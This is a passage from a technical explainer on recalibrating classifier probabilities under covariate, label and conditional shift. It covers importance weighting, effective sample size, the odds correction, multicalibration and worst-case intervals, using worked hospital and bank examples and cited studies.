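of the target frequency. Here n is the size of the calibration set, c is a constant that is the same for all distributions, and the bins hold roughly equal shares of the source. The theorem also requires n to be at least c·(U/L)²·B·(ln(6B/α))². Without a shift, U/L is 1 and the bound has the same form as for i.i.d. data. If the largest weight is twice the smallest, the bound is four times as wide. Because the error falls with the square root of n, it then takes 16 times the data to get back to the original width.

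In the hospital example, U/L is 16, so the bound grows by a factor of 256 and the data requirement by a factor of about 65,000. Even if c were only 1, the theorem would require at least about 105,000 calibration points for 10 bins and α = 0.1.

The actual loss of precision is far smaller. A standard measure of it is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted points that would give an average about as precise as the weighted one:

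n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

For the 1,000 patients, this is 1,000² / (800 × 0.0625 + 200 × 16) = 308. The hospital therefore needs about 3.25 times the data, and not 65,000 times. Hoeffding's inequality also holds for weighted averages if n_eff takes the place of the number of points. With 10 bins and α = 0.1, this gives an ε of 0.093, compared with 0.051 for 1,000 unweighted points. (This covers only the chance in the labels. In general the mix of inputs in the sample also varies, which adds to the error.)

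The theorem is so pessimistic because its proof multiplies several worst cases that cannot all occur together. The proof first bounds the error in a bin's average weight by assuming that weights can be as large as U. It then takes the reciprocal of that average, which can magnify the error by 1/L², and multiplies by U again to allow for the largest possible weight on a label. If all weights lie between L and U, an elementary inequality shows that n_eff is at least 4r/(1 + r)² times the number of points, where r = U/L. This fraction is 8/9 for r = 2 and 22% for r = 16. In the random forest simulation, the weights range from 0 to 8, so L is 0 and the theorem does not apply, but the expected effective sample is still 42% of the calibration set.

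Related theory for prediction sets supports the milder estimate. Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels, or an interval, that contains the true outcome with a chosen probability (its coverage). *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves that the coverage error of a weighted version scales as √((1 + χ²)/m), where m is the number of calibration points and χ² is the variance of the weights in the source, and that no other threshold rule for the same score does better on every problem. In the hospital example χ² is 2.25, so the effective sample size, m/(1 + χ²), is 1,000/3.25, which is again about 308. However, the effective sample size is a guide and not a complete error bound. *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) explicitly makes no claim that it alone determines the error, because the constants in the paper's bounds also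 depend on the largest weight.

### Estimating the weights

The weights are almost never known. A common way to estimate them is to train a discriminator, the same kind of classifier used to test for a change in the input distribution. If it is trained on equal numbers of source and target inputs, and g(x) is its probability that input x came from the source, then w(x) = (1 − g(x))/g(x). A g of 0.8 gives a weight of 0.25, and a g of 0.2 gives a weight of 4. The discriminator's probabilities must be accurate, especially near 0, where underestimating g by one percentage point, at 0.01 instead of 0.02, raises the weight from 49 to 99.

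With estimated weights, Gupta and his co-authors prove only asymptotic calibration. They assume that the largest error in any weight shrinks to zero as the unlabelled sample grows, and show that the weighted bin averages then converge to the target frequencies. If every estimated weight is within Δ of the truth, a short calculation shows that the weighted average moves by at most 2Δ/L. A finite-sample bound on Δ would therefore give a finite-sample guarantee, but no such bound can hold for every distribution.

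To see why, suppose that the inputs in a bin fall into many cells, all equally common in the source, and that a random half of the cells always have label 1 and the rest label 0. In one case, the target is the same as the source, so the frequency of label 1 is 0.5. In another, cells with label 1 have a weight of 1.5 and the others a weight of 0.5, so the target frequency is 0.75. If there are so many cells that none appears twice in the data, the labelled source sample and the unlabelled target sample look the same in both cases. Any forecast is then off by at least 0.125 in one of them, even though covariate shift holds and U/L is only 3. The asymptotic result relies on the fact that, for a fixed number of cells, the weights can be learned from a large enough sample, but no single sample size is enough for every number of cells.

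The user can avoid this problem by assuming that the weights are simple. In the hospital example, they depend only on whether a patient lives alone, and the second hospital can estimate the share of patients who live alone by counting them. With 1,000 unlabelled patients in the bin, the estimated share is within 0.039 of the true share with probability at least 90%. The two groups' rates differ by 0.6, so this adds at most 0.023 to the forecast's error. Such a guarantee is not distribution-free, because it assumes that no other difference between the patients matters.

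A second way to reduce the dependence on the weights is to add a model m̂(x) of the probability of label 1 given the input. The estimate for a bin is then the average of m̂ over the unlabelled target inputs, plus the weighted average of Y − m̂(X) over the labelled source points. The second term averages zero if m̂ is right, whatever the weights are, and corrects any error in m̂ if the weights are right. Statisticians call such an estimate doubly robust because either m̂ or the weights can be wrong, but not both.

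Suppose the hospital estimates the weight of patients who live alone as 2 instead of 4. Weighting alone then gives 0.60 instead of 0.68. Suppose also that m̂ gives the two groups 0.3 and 0.7 instead of 0.2 and 0.8, so its average over the target patients is 0.62. The doubly robust estimate is 0.653, which is closer to 0.68 than either, because its error is the product of the errors in the weights and in m̂. *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2022) proves a product bound of this kind for prediction sets.

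For probabilities, however, later results still leave a user with estimated weights and no structural assumption with only the guarantee of 2020. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) claims the first finite-sample guarantees for doubly robust methods under covariate shift, but they apply to learning a new model, not to recalibrating an old one. Its sharpest result also requires the true relation between input and label to belong to a known parametric family. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) adjusts the weights so that the weighted source points match the target inputs in estimated risk. The match only has to be approximate, with an error that vanishes as the samples grow, so the protection is asymptotic.

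### Weighted temperature scaling

Weights also work with methods that fit a curve, such as temperature scaling, where each calibration point's loss is multiplied by its weight. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) shows that the expected weighted loss on the source equals the expected loss on the target if the shift is a covariate shift and the weights are correct. The fitted temperature is then the right one for the target, although the forecasts still lack a distribution-free guarantee.

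In *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020) tested weighted temperature scaling on image classifiers. They trained the discriminator on the classifier's internal features and also recalibrated it with temperature scaling. Their upper bound on the squared calibration error includes the discriminator's squared error multiplied by (1 + U)⁴. If the largest weight is U = 4, this factor is 625, so the bound is uninformative unless the discriminator is nearly perfect.

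Weights are large where target inputs are rare in the source, so Park and colleagues also trained new features that make source and target hard to tell apart. This step, which they describe as a heuristic, brings the weights closer to 1, but two images with similar new features can still have different label probabilities. The table shows the calibration error on the target for five of their seven shifts, averaged over ten runs. MNIST and USPS contain handwritten digits, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and the shift in the last row is from camera pictures of office objects to product pictures from Amazon.

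| Source → target | Raw scores | Temperature scaling | With weights | With weights and new features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS → MNIST | 42.4% | 36.9% | 7.7% | 10.6% |
| MNIST → USPS | 21.3% | 12.2% | 15.9% | 10.9% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 33.9% | 28.6% | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| MNIST → SVHN | 60.0% | 10.3% | 25.5% | 8.6% |
| Camera → Amazon | 35.1% | 66.2% | 65.9% | 21.3% |

Weights alone worked very well in the first row but did worse than ordinary temperature scaling in the second and fourth. In the last row, recalibration using only 74 camera pictures had nearly doubled the error, and adding weights barely changed the result. Combining weights with new features beat ordinary temperature scaling in all five rows, so most of the reliable gain may come from the features rather than the weights.

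The results also varied between runs on the same data. For MNIST → SVHN, the calibration error with weights alone had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. Park and his colleagues traced the variation to the discriminator, whose weights for the same image differed greatly from run to run. For MNIST → USPS the weights varied even more, but the calibration error varied less. They attribute this to many source images being relevant to USPS, so that the errors averaged out, whereas only a few MNIST images had appreciable weight for SVHN. Handwritten digits and photographs of house numbers also seem unlikely to satisfy the assumptions. The inputs hardly overlap, so we cannot tell from the data whether the labels depend on them in the same way.

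Weighting works much better when the shift is mild enough for the two distributions to overlap and the assumption holds by construction. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) tests conformal prediction intervals on recorded robot movements under a controlled shift. The intervals were meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time. As the shift grew, the coverage of the unweighted intervals fell from 90.2% to 55.0%. At the strongest shift, coverage was 91.0% with the true weights and almost the same with learned weights. The effective sample size fell from 500 to 73, so the hospital's loss of two thirds is not extreme. The experiment tested prediction intervals rather than probabilities, but correcting either one for the shift takes the same weights.

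### Label shift and the odds correction

Label shift is easier to correct, because the weights belong to the classes and there are only two of them. Let π be the frequency of label 1 in the source and π′ its frequency in the target. By Bayes' rule, the odds of label 1 given an input are the overall odds π/(1 − π) multiplied by a likelihood ratio, the number of times more common the input is in class 1 than in class 0. Label shift leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged. A calibrated probability p therefore becomes p′, where

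p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

Suppose the positive class falls from 50% to 10% of cases. The overall odds fall from 1 to 1/9, so the correction divides the odds of every forecast by 9. A calibrated forecast of 0.3 has odds of 0.429, which become 0.0476, a probability of 0.045. On the log-odds scale, the correction adds the same constant to every forecast, here −2.2. It is therefore Platt scaling with the slope b fixed at 1, and only the intercept a has to be found.

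The correction assumes that p was calibrated on the source. If a model assigns 0.3 to cases that have label 1 half of the time in the source, the true frequency of label 1 among them in the target is 0.1, but the formula gives 0.045. Recalibrating on the source before correcting the odds avoids this error. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, observe that the formula also holds exactly for the frequencies in bins, because the share of each class that falls in a bin does not change. Histogram binning on the source, followed by correction of the B bin averages, therefore requires no assumptions about the original scores.

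Prediction sets do not need the correction if one calibrates a separate threshold for each class, using only calibration points of that class. The coverage guarantee then holds for any class frequencies. Probabilities cannot avoid the correction this way, because they have to change when the class frequencies do.

### Estimating the new class frequency

If the new frequency is unknown, the user can work it out from the model's error rates, just as the clinic worked out its share of flu patients from the share with fever. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of positive cases and 10% of negative cases in the source, and 17% of the unlabelled target cases. Then

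0.8π′ + 0.1(1 − π′) = 0.17,

so π′ = 0.07/0.7 = 0.10. With more than two classes, the same idea gives one equation per predicted class, with coefficients from the table of predicted against true classes (the confusion matrix). This method, known as Black Box Shift Estimation, treats the classifier as a black box, which need not be accurate or calibrated.

Besides label shift, it requires that every class in the target also occur in the source and that the equations have a unique solution. With two classes, the solution is unique if the classifier flags positives and negatives at different rates. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2025) gives the general condition for any method: no class's input distribution may be a weighted combination of the other classes' distributions. The closer the two flagging rates are, the more any error grows. Here an error in the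 17% is divided by 0.7, but with rates of 55% and 45% it would be divided by 0.1. Errors in the rates also matter, especially for rare classes. If the false positive rate were really 0.12, the true π′ would be 0.074, about a quarter lower than the estimate.

Maximum likelihood uses more of the information in the scores by choosing the class frequencies that make the observed target scores most probable. One algorithm starts with the source frequency, corrects every target score with the formula above, takes the average corrected score as the new frequency, and repeats until the frequency stops changing. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that this approach tends to work better in practice when the user calibrates the classifier first, but that its theory requires calibrated scores from the start.

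*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) shows why calibration is needed, using an example where the error is proportional to both the miscalibration and the size of the shift. Suppose a classifier is right for 80% of each class and the classes are equally common in the source, so its two calibrated scores are 0.8 and 0.2. If positives fall to 10% in the target, the classifier flags 26% of cases, and maximum likelihood with the calibrated scores correctly estimates 10% positives. If the classifier is overconfident and outputs 0.9 and 0.1 instead, the same calculation gives 20%. The confusion-matrix method would still give 10%, because it uses the observed error rates and does not depend on how confident the scores are.

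### How errors carry over to the target

Podkopaev and Ramdas bound the error of the corrected bin averages by the sum of two terms. The first is 2κ times the error of the source averages, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero class weight. The second is twice the largest error in a class weight, divided by the smallest nonzero weight. They sum the errors in the averages over all classes in each bin. When positives fall from 50% to 10%, the weights are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for class 1 and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for class 0, so κ is 9. A source error of 0.051 in the probability of label 1 then makes the first term equivalent to an error of 0.92 in the corrected probability. An error in a probability cannot exceed 1, so this bound is almost uninformative.

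The bound is again loose for most forecasts. The correction compresses low probabilities, so an error of 0.051 at a source average of 0.3 shrinks to 0.011 in the target. At a source average of 0.9, the correction stretches the same error to 0.18, because it maps 0.951 to 0.68 when the corrected value should be 0.5. With two classes, the slope of the correction never exceeds κ, which is 9 here, so no error can grow by more than a factor of 9. Because the positive class has become rare, forecasts that were close to 1 in the source need the most calibration data.

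The second term shrinks at a known rate, which is an advantage over covariate shift. There are only as many weights as classes, and each comes from frequencies that the user can count. Suppose the two error rates in the earlier example are known and there are 10,000 unlabelled target cases. With probability at least 95%, the share of flagged cases is then within 0.014 of its true value, and π′ is within 0.02 of 0.10. This error in π′ alone could move a forecast that should be 0.5 after correction to anywhere between about 0.44 and 0.55. The error is not negligible, but the guarantee holds in finite samples with estimated weights. Podkopaev and Ramdas expect label shift to be the easier problem, since covariate shift usually involves estimating a weight function of many variables.

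Their experiments agree with the theory. In a simulation with two bell-shaped classes, the share of positives rose from 50% in the source to 80% in the target. Cases with a source probability of 0.5 then had a true probability of 0.8, and uncorrected histogram binning was clearly wrong. The corrected bins were almost perfectly calibrated, and estimated weights did about as well as true ones. They also tested the correction on white wine ratings, using logistic regression to predict whether a wine scored at least 7 out of 10. The share of wines that did was 20% in the source and 50% in the target. Over four random splits of the data, the corrected forecasts lay close to the observed frequencies, although the weights were estimated from only about 700 source wines and 400 target wines. But Podkopaev and Ramdas created both shifts themselves, the second by resampling, so the label shift assumption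 held by design, and the experiments don't show how often it holds in practice.

*Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) analyses equal-mass binning using a risk that includes both calibration error and lost sharpness, and adapts the method to label shift. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) uses the class weights to estimate a model's calibration error on the target data without target labels. This estimate also relies on the assumption of label shift, so it cannot be used to test that assumption.

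### When reweighting fails

Reweighting cannot correct for target inputs that never occur in the source. Suppose that 10% of the second hospital's patients in the bin come from a nursing home and that the first hospital had no such patients. If the weighted average for the other 90% is 0.68, the true frequency for the bin can be anything from 0.61 to 0.71, depending on how many of the nursing-home patients are readmitted. If they made up 50% of the bin, the range would be 0.34 to 0.84. The weighted average cannot reveal this uncertainty because it is calculated only from source patients. Under label shift, a class that is absent from the source causes the same problem.

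Inputs that are rare but not absent in the source cause extreme weights. In a bin with 999 patients of weight 0.5 and one of weight 500, the effective sample size is 4, and the label of that one patient moves the forecast by 0.5. The result can be worse if the sample contains no such patient. When one source patient in 1,000 is of this type, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. All the weights are then 0.5, and the effective sample size is 1,000 even though the forecast ignores half of the target. One check is to compare the average weight in the bin with the bin's share of target inputs divided by its share of source inputs. The two should be about equal, but here the average weight is half the ratio.

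Practitioners often cap large weights, which reduces variance but adds bias. If the hospital caps its weights at 2, the effective sample grows from 308 to 424 patients, but the forecast drops from 0.68 to 0.60. More calibration data would not remove this bias, because the average converges to the frequency in a population with the wrong mix. In the robot experiment, the source reweighted with learned weights stayed within 1% of the target in total variation (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event). With weights capped at 5, it moved further from the target as the shift grew stronger.

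Weights computed correctly for the wrong kind of shift can leave the whole error in place. If every bin keeps its share of patients, the readmission score has the same distribution in both hospitals. A hospital that assumes label shift will then estimate that the frequency of readmission has not changed, and will keep its forecast of 0.32 when the true value is 0.68. Assuming that only the inputs have changed is just as harmful under label shift. When positives fall from 50% to 10%, the probability for inputs that were at 0.3 drops to 0.045, but no reweighting of those inputs can bring their average below 0.3.

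A failed correction does not show which assumption was wrong. Afrin and Shihab's label-shift correction made language-model judges worse on real transfers, but they do not infer conditional shift from that failure alone. The estimated weights may have been poor, or the source may have lacked the relevant inputs.

Labels from the target population avoid most of these problems. With an effective sample size of 308, the first hospital's 1,000 labelled patients give about the same precision as 308 labelled patients from the second. If the second hospital can wait for that many outcomes, it can use ordinary histogram binning without weights or assumptions about the shift that has already happened. If it cannot wait, multicalibration can sometimes replace the weights, provided that the original calibration data covered the groups whose shares later change.

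## Preparing for a shift that is not known in advance

Reweighting requires a sample of inputs or scores from the target population. A company that sells one readmission model to fifty hospitals may not have such a sample when it recalibrates the model, and a bank that wants this year's probabilities to hold for next year's customers cannot yet have one. Both can prepare by using multicalibration, which calibrates the forecasts within many groups so that they stay calibrated when the sizes of the groups change. They can also compute a worst-case interval, which contains the true frequency if the shift stays within a stated limit.

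### Calibration within every group

In the hospital example, histogram binning gives every patient in the bin a forecast of 0.32. This is wrong for both the 80% who live with family, whose true frequency is 0.2, and the 20% who live alone, whose true frequency is 0.8. Separate forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 are right for each group and therefore for any mixture of the two. In the second hospital, where the shares are reversed, the average forecast rises to the correct 0.68 without a change to the model.

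Multicalibration extends this idea to a whole collection of groups, which may overlap. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018 as a fairness requirement, because a model that is calibrated overall can still underestimate the risk of a minority. Roth, in *Uncertain*, a draft textbook, measures the squared calibration error in a group g by

K(g) = Σ P(f(X) = v | g)·(v − q(v, g))²,

where the sum runs over all forecasts v, and q(v, g) is the true frequency of label 1 among members of g with forecast v. A model is multicalibrated with tolerance τ if K(g) is at most τ divided by the group's share of the population, for every g in the collection. Small groups therefore get weaker protection. With τ = 0.001, the typical error (the square root of K) can be 0.1 in a group that makes up 10% of the population and 0.32 in a group that makes up 1%.

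The standard algorithm corrects one group and one forecast at a time:

1. Round all scores to a grid with spacing τ.
2. For each group g and forecast v, take the calibration points in g with forecast v and compute their average label. Multiply the squared gap between this average and v by these points' share of the calibration set.
3. Add up the products for each group. If no group's total exceeds τ, stop.
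4. Otherwise, find the pair (g, v) with the largest product. Change the forecast for its members to their average label, rounded to the grid, and return to step 2.

Suppose the hospital's bin is the whole calibration set, every forecast starts at 0.32 and τ is 0.01. The product is 0.2 × 0.48² = 0.046 for patients who live alone and 0.8 × 0.12² = 0.012 for the others. The algorithm changes the forecasts for patients who live alone to 0.8, then changes the forecasts for the others to 0.2, and stops.

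When groups overlap, a correction for patients over 80 can spoil an earlier one for patients who live alone. The algorithm still stops, because each correction lowers the Brier score on the calibration set. Without rounding, the reduction equals the product from step 2. As long as some group exceeds the tolerance, its products for at most 1/τ + 1 forecasts sum to more than τ, so the largest is at least τ²/2. Rounding takes away at most τ²/4, so each correction lowers the score by at least τ²/4. Since the Brier score lies between 0 and 1, the algorithm makes at most 4/τ² corrections, or 40,000 for τ = 0.01.

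To use the result on new patients, the hospital has to keep the list of corrections and apply them in their original order, since a patient's current forecast determines which later corrections apply. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) points out that the original pseudocode left this step out.

### Why the calibration survives covariate shift

The transfer argument needs a slightly more general version of multicalibration, in which weighting functions h(x) take the place of groups. A group is the special case where h is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. This version also uses absolute errors instead of squared ones. For every h in the collection, it requires that

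Σ |E[h(X)·(Y − v)·1{f(X) = v}]| ≤ β,

where the sum again runs over all forecasts v, the average is over the source, and 1{f(X) = v} is 1 for inputs with forecast v and 0 for all others.

The ℓ1 calibration error on the target is the same sum without h, with the averages taken over the target. Under covariate shift, the target average of (Y − v)·1{f(X) = v} equals the source average of w(X)·(Y − v)·1{f(X) = v}, as in reweighting. If the importance weight w is in the collection, the requirement with h = w bounds the target error by β. The same forecasts satisfy this bound on every target whose weight is in the collection, so the forecaster doesn't need to know which weight is the right one.

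Groups can be used instead of weighting functions if the weight depends only on group membership, but the error can then grow. If the sum is at most β for each group, the hospital's weights of 0.25 and 4 give a target error of at most 0.25β + 4β = 4.25β. Errors in forecasts for patients who live alone count four times as much because these patients' share is four times as large in the target.

If the true weight is not in the collection, Roth shows that the target error is at most β plus the average distance, over the source, between w and the closest function h. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves a related transfer theorem. The protection covers only the characteristics that were included. Suppose half of the first hospital's patients who live alone have a home nurse, and that 70% of these are readmitted, against 90% of those without a nurse. The forecast of 0.8 is right on average.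 If nobody in the second hospital has a home nurse, the true frequency there is 0.9. The forecast is then off by 0.1 for 80% of the patients, which gives a calibration error of 0.08. Roth's bound is 0.8, so it is very loose here.

Calibration on the target is also useful before any target labels arrive. The average forecast is within β of the target's average label, and a hospital can use unlabelled patients' forecasts to estimate the error rate of a decision rule such as "treat everyone whose forecast is above 0.5" to within β.

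### A test on two health surveys

In *Universal adaptability*, Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) estimate a target average by training one multicalibrated model on the source and averaging its forecasts over the target inputs. The usual method instead estimates importance weights for each new target. Their theorem states that the error of the multicalibrated estimate exceeds that of the weighted estimate by at most the multicalibration error plus a term for how badly the chosen class of weights fits the true shift.

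Kim and colleagues tested this on 15-year mortality in two US household surveys. The source had 20,050 adults, of whom 27.7% died, and the target had 19,738, of whom 17.6% died. People aged 75 or over made up 13.7% of the source and 6.8% of the target, and White respondents made up 42.6% and 75.8%. They trained a random forest on the source and then multicalibrated it, using ridge regression (a linear regression that penalises large coefficients) to search for weighting functions under which the forecasts were biased. The table gives the absolute error of the estimated mortality in percentage points.

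| Target population | True mortality | Source average | Weighted, one set of weights | Weighted separately for the group | Random forest | Multicalibrated forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.6% | 10.1 | 2.4 | – | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Age 18–24 | 2.2% | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| Age 75 and over | 86.3% | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| White | 18.7% | 18.6 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
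| Black | 18.9% | 4.1 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Hispanic | 10.2% | 8.2 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

The multicalibrated forest had a smaller error than the plain forest in 11 of the 12 groups, all except the oldest. It also beat the weights fitted separately to each group in 7 of the 12, although it used no target data in training. Overall, a forest trained on reweighted source data had a slightly smaller error, 0.35 points, but it has to be retrained for every new target.

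A second experiment shows that the choice of weighting functions matters. Kim and colleagues predicted whether people had voted in the 2014 US midterm election, using 31,319 online interviews as the source, and gradually exaggerated the difference between the source and a reference sample. Multicalibration with ridge regression kept the error low even under extreme shifts. When they used decision trees to search for weighting functions instead, the error stayed low when a tree had generated the shift but became considerable when a logistic formula had.

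These results are weaker than they look for someone who needs calibrated probabilities, because both the theorem and the experiments concern averages. The theorem uses a weaker property called multiaccuracy, which requires the average forecast to match the average label under every weighting function but does not check each forecast value separately. Suppose half of a group gets a forecast of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, while the true frequencies are 0.7 and 0.3. The average forecast is correct at 0.5, but every forecast is off by 0.2. A guarantee for each forecast value requires the full version with the sum over v. *HappyMap* (2023) later extended the approach to prediction and uncertainty estimates for unknown targets, and *Multi-CATE* (2024) extended it to the effects of medical or other treatments.

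### What a richer collection costs

A larger collection of groups covers more possible shifts and requires little additional data. In Roth's analysis, the achievable tolerance is proportional to the fifth root of ln(|G|/α)/n, apart from slowly growing factors, where |G| is the number of groups, α the failure probability and n the size of the calibration set. At α = 0.1, going from 10 groups to 1,000 only doubles the data needed for the same tolerance.

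However, halving the tolerance takes 2⁵ = 32 times as much data. Because the tolerance limits a squared error, halving the typical error takes about 1,000 times as much, compared with four times for histogram binning. The constants are also very large. For 20 groups, a tolerance of 0.1 on the calibration set and α = 0.1, the theorem needs about 30 billion cases to guarantee a tolerance of 0.2 on the population. It shows how the data requirement grows but is unsuitable for choosing a sample size. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) note that the standard algorithm is known to use data inefficiently and overfit easily, which led Haghtalab and colleagues to design alternatives with better bounds in 2023.

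With a few groups that do not overlap, applying histogram binning within each group is simpler and gives a far better guarantee. Two groups and 10 bins make 20 cells. With 1,000 calibration points in each cell and α = 0.1, the binning formula gives ε = 0.055 for all cells at once, hardly more than the 0.051 for 10 bins. The bound also holds, without the factor of 4.25, on every target where the shift changes only the sizes of the cells, because it applies to each cell rather than to a weighted sum. The method becomes impractical when there are many characteristics. Ten yes-or-no characteristics give 1,024 combinations, and with 10 bins and 1,000 points per cell the bank would need about 10 million labelled cases. The iterative algorithm avoids this because it has to be right for each characteristic but not for each combination.

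### Whether it improves on ordinary recalibration

Hansen and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two text and two image data sets. For each data set, they defined between 10 and 20 overlapping groups, mostly by characteristics such as race, sex and age, and measured the calibration error in the worst group. Even if the shift is unknown, the target's ℓ1 calibration error cannot exceed that of the worst group, provided the target mixes the groups in new proportions but leaves each group's make-up unchanged.

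On the tabular datasets, multicalibration did not reduce the worst group's error for simple neural networks, which were already well calibrated in most groups after ordinary training. It helped models that started out badly calibrated, as well as large image and language models. The results depended strongly on the algorithm's settings, so users may have to try many of them to avoid overfitting. Platt scaling and isotonic regression sometimes did nearly as well, with no settings to choose and much less computation. Multicalibration also needs labelled cases that could otherwise have been used to train the model.

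These findings are compatible with those of Kim and his colleagues, whose plain forest was 6 points off for the youngest adults and so had a large group error to correct. Similarly, in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026), models trained on weak labels, which give only partial or indirect information about the true outcome, were less well calibrated than normally trained models, and correction was especially useful for them. But Hansen and his co-authors assumed a single distribution, so they tested calibration within groups and not transfer to a new target. It is reasonable to start with isotonic regression or histogram binning, check each group on fresh labels, and multicalibrate only if some group is clearly miscalibrated.

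### Conditional shift and calibration across environments

Multicalibration does not protect against conditional shift, because the transfer argument relies on each input keeping the same label probability. If a recession doubles everyone's risk, forecasts that were calibrated in every group become too low in all of them, no matter how rich the collection of groups is.

*Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) lets the weighting functions depend on the label as well as the input. To cover a given shift, the collection of weighting functions must contain the ratio of target to source probability as a function of input and label. No forecaster can stay calibrated under every such shift. Suppose a forecast v is calibrated, and the target doubles the weight of every case with label 1. The frequency of label 1 at that forecast becomes 2v/(1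 + v), which differs from v unless v is 0 or 1. One set of forecasts can therefore stay calibrated only under shifts that leave the frequency of label 1 at each forecast unchanged. The paper proves that its extended form of multicalibration is equivalent to this stability, known as invariance.

A user with labelled data from several hospitals or years can check for invariance directly by comparing the outcome frequencies at each score. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that assigns patients a 0.9 probability of illness when the true frequency is 0.85 in one hospital and 0.95 in another. No recalibration map that uses only the score can fix this, because any single value is off by at least 0.05 in one of the two hospitals. If the frequencies at each score agree across all hospitals, one map can calibrate the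 model in all of them, and therefore also on any mixture of their patients.

Wald and his colleagues also ask when calibration carries over to a hospital unlike any in the data. In their example of lung cancer, infections visible on an X-ray relate to the disease in the same way everywhere, but the marks that technicians put on X-rays relate to it differently in each hospital. A model that relies on such unstable features can fail badly in a new hospital. One of their theorems assumes that all features are normally distributed within each class and that the classifier applies a one-to-one function to a weighted sum of them. If the classifier is perfectly calibrated in more than twice as many environments as there are unstable features (at least 21 hospitals for ten such features), and the environments are not arranged in some exceptional way, it must give the unstable features zero weight.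 It is then calibrated in every environment that meets the theorem's assumptions.

The theorem also assumes that there are no hidden variables and that the environment does not affect the label directly. A recession violates the second assumption if it causes defaults among borrowers whose applications look the same as before. The theorem also requires perfect calibration, which real models never achieve. Wald and his colleagues use calibration across environments to choose between models, fit a robust version of isotonic regression, or add a term to the training objective. They report better performance on unseen environments in four benchmark data sets and a version of MNIST with coloured digits. These results support the method as a heuristic, but a bank with records from three years of growth has no guarantee for a recession.

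### Intervals for a shift of limited size

A bank that cannot rule out conditional shift can still limit its size. Let w(x, y) be the number of times likelier a combination of input and label is under the target than under the source, and suppose that within a bin the largest weight is at most Γ times the smallest. If q is the source frequency of label 1 in the bin, a is the average weight of the cases with label 1, and b is the average weight of those with label 0, the target frequency is

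q′ = q·a / (q·a + (1 − q)·b).

The odds of label 1 are therefore multiplied by a/b, which lies between 1/Γ and Γ. This gives the interval

q / (q + Γ(1 − q)) ≤ q′ ≤ Γq / (Γq + 1 − q).

For q = 0.3 and Γ = 2, the odds of 0.43 can fall to 0.21 or rise to 0.86, so the target frequency lies between 0.18 and 0.46. The interval cannot be narrower, because a shift that gives cases with label 1 twice the weight of the others reaches the upper end, and one that gives them half the weight reaches the lower end.

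| Source frequency | Γ = 1.5 | Γ = 2 | Γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.013–0.030 | 0.010–0.039 | 0.005–0.075 |
| 0.10 | 0.07–0.14 | 0.05–0.18 | 0.03–0.31 |
| 0.30 | 0.22–0.39 | 0.18–0.46 | 0.10–0.63 |
| 0.50 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.33–0.67 | 0.20–0.80 |

Γ limits the change in the odds, not the frequency. A recession that doubles the default rate from 10% to 20% multiplies the odds by 2.25, so an interval with Γ = 2 narrowly excludes the new rate. The bank must also allow for sampling error by applying Γ to both ends of the interval from the binning guarantee. With an observed average of 0.3 and ε = 0.051, the interval for Γ = 2 widens to between 0.14 and 0.52.

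A limit in total variation applies to the whole distribution, so the entire shift can fall within one bin. If the shift is at most ρ, no event's probability changes by more than ρ. In the worst case for a bin that holds a share m of the source, the shift moves a mass of ρ from the bin's cases with label 0 to those with label 1. The bin keeps its size, and its frequency of label 1 rises from q to q + ρ/m, or to 1 if that is smaller. The frequency can likewise fall to q − ρ/m, or to 0 if that is larger. A shift of only 0.02 can therefore move the frequency of a bin that holds a tenth of the population by 0.02/0.1 = 0.2, from 0.3 to anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5. If the bin holds 2% of the population, the interval runs from 0 to 1.

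Such a shift cannot move every bin this far, because the total probability mass it can move is limited. The ℓ1 calibration error over all bins grows by at most 2ρ, here 0.04. A limit in total variation therefore constrains average calibration fairly tightly but constrains a small bin of risky borrowers only loosely. For that bin, a limit Γ within the bin is more useful. Using fewer, larger bins narrows the intervals but reduces sharpness.

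Both kinds of interval allow for covariate shift, label shift and conditional shift, but only if the actual shift stays within the assumed limit. Unlabelled target data can give a lower bound on ρ but not an upper bound, because they do not reveal the label probabilities. Past records are more useful for setting a limit. A bank with fifteen years of default records can compute how much the odds in each bin changed from year to year and use the largest factor as Γ, but the next recession may be worse than any in its records.

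The same difficulty appears in related work on prediction sets. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) assumes that class frequencies stay the same and that inputs within each class move by at most a distance known in advance. In its experiments on small photographs of ten kinds of object with moderate added noise, sets calibrated on clean images contained the true class 52% of the time instead of the intended 80%. A method that used unlabelled noisy images raised this to 91% but increased the average set size from 0.9 to 3.8 classes, whereas sets calibrated on labelled noisy images averaged only 2.3.

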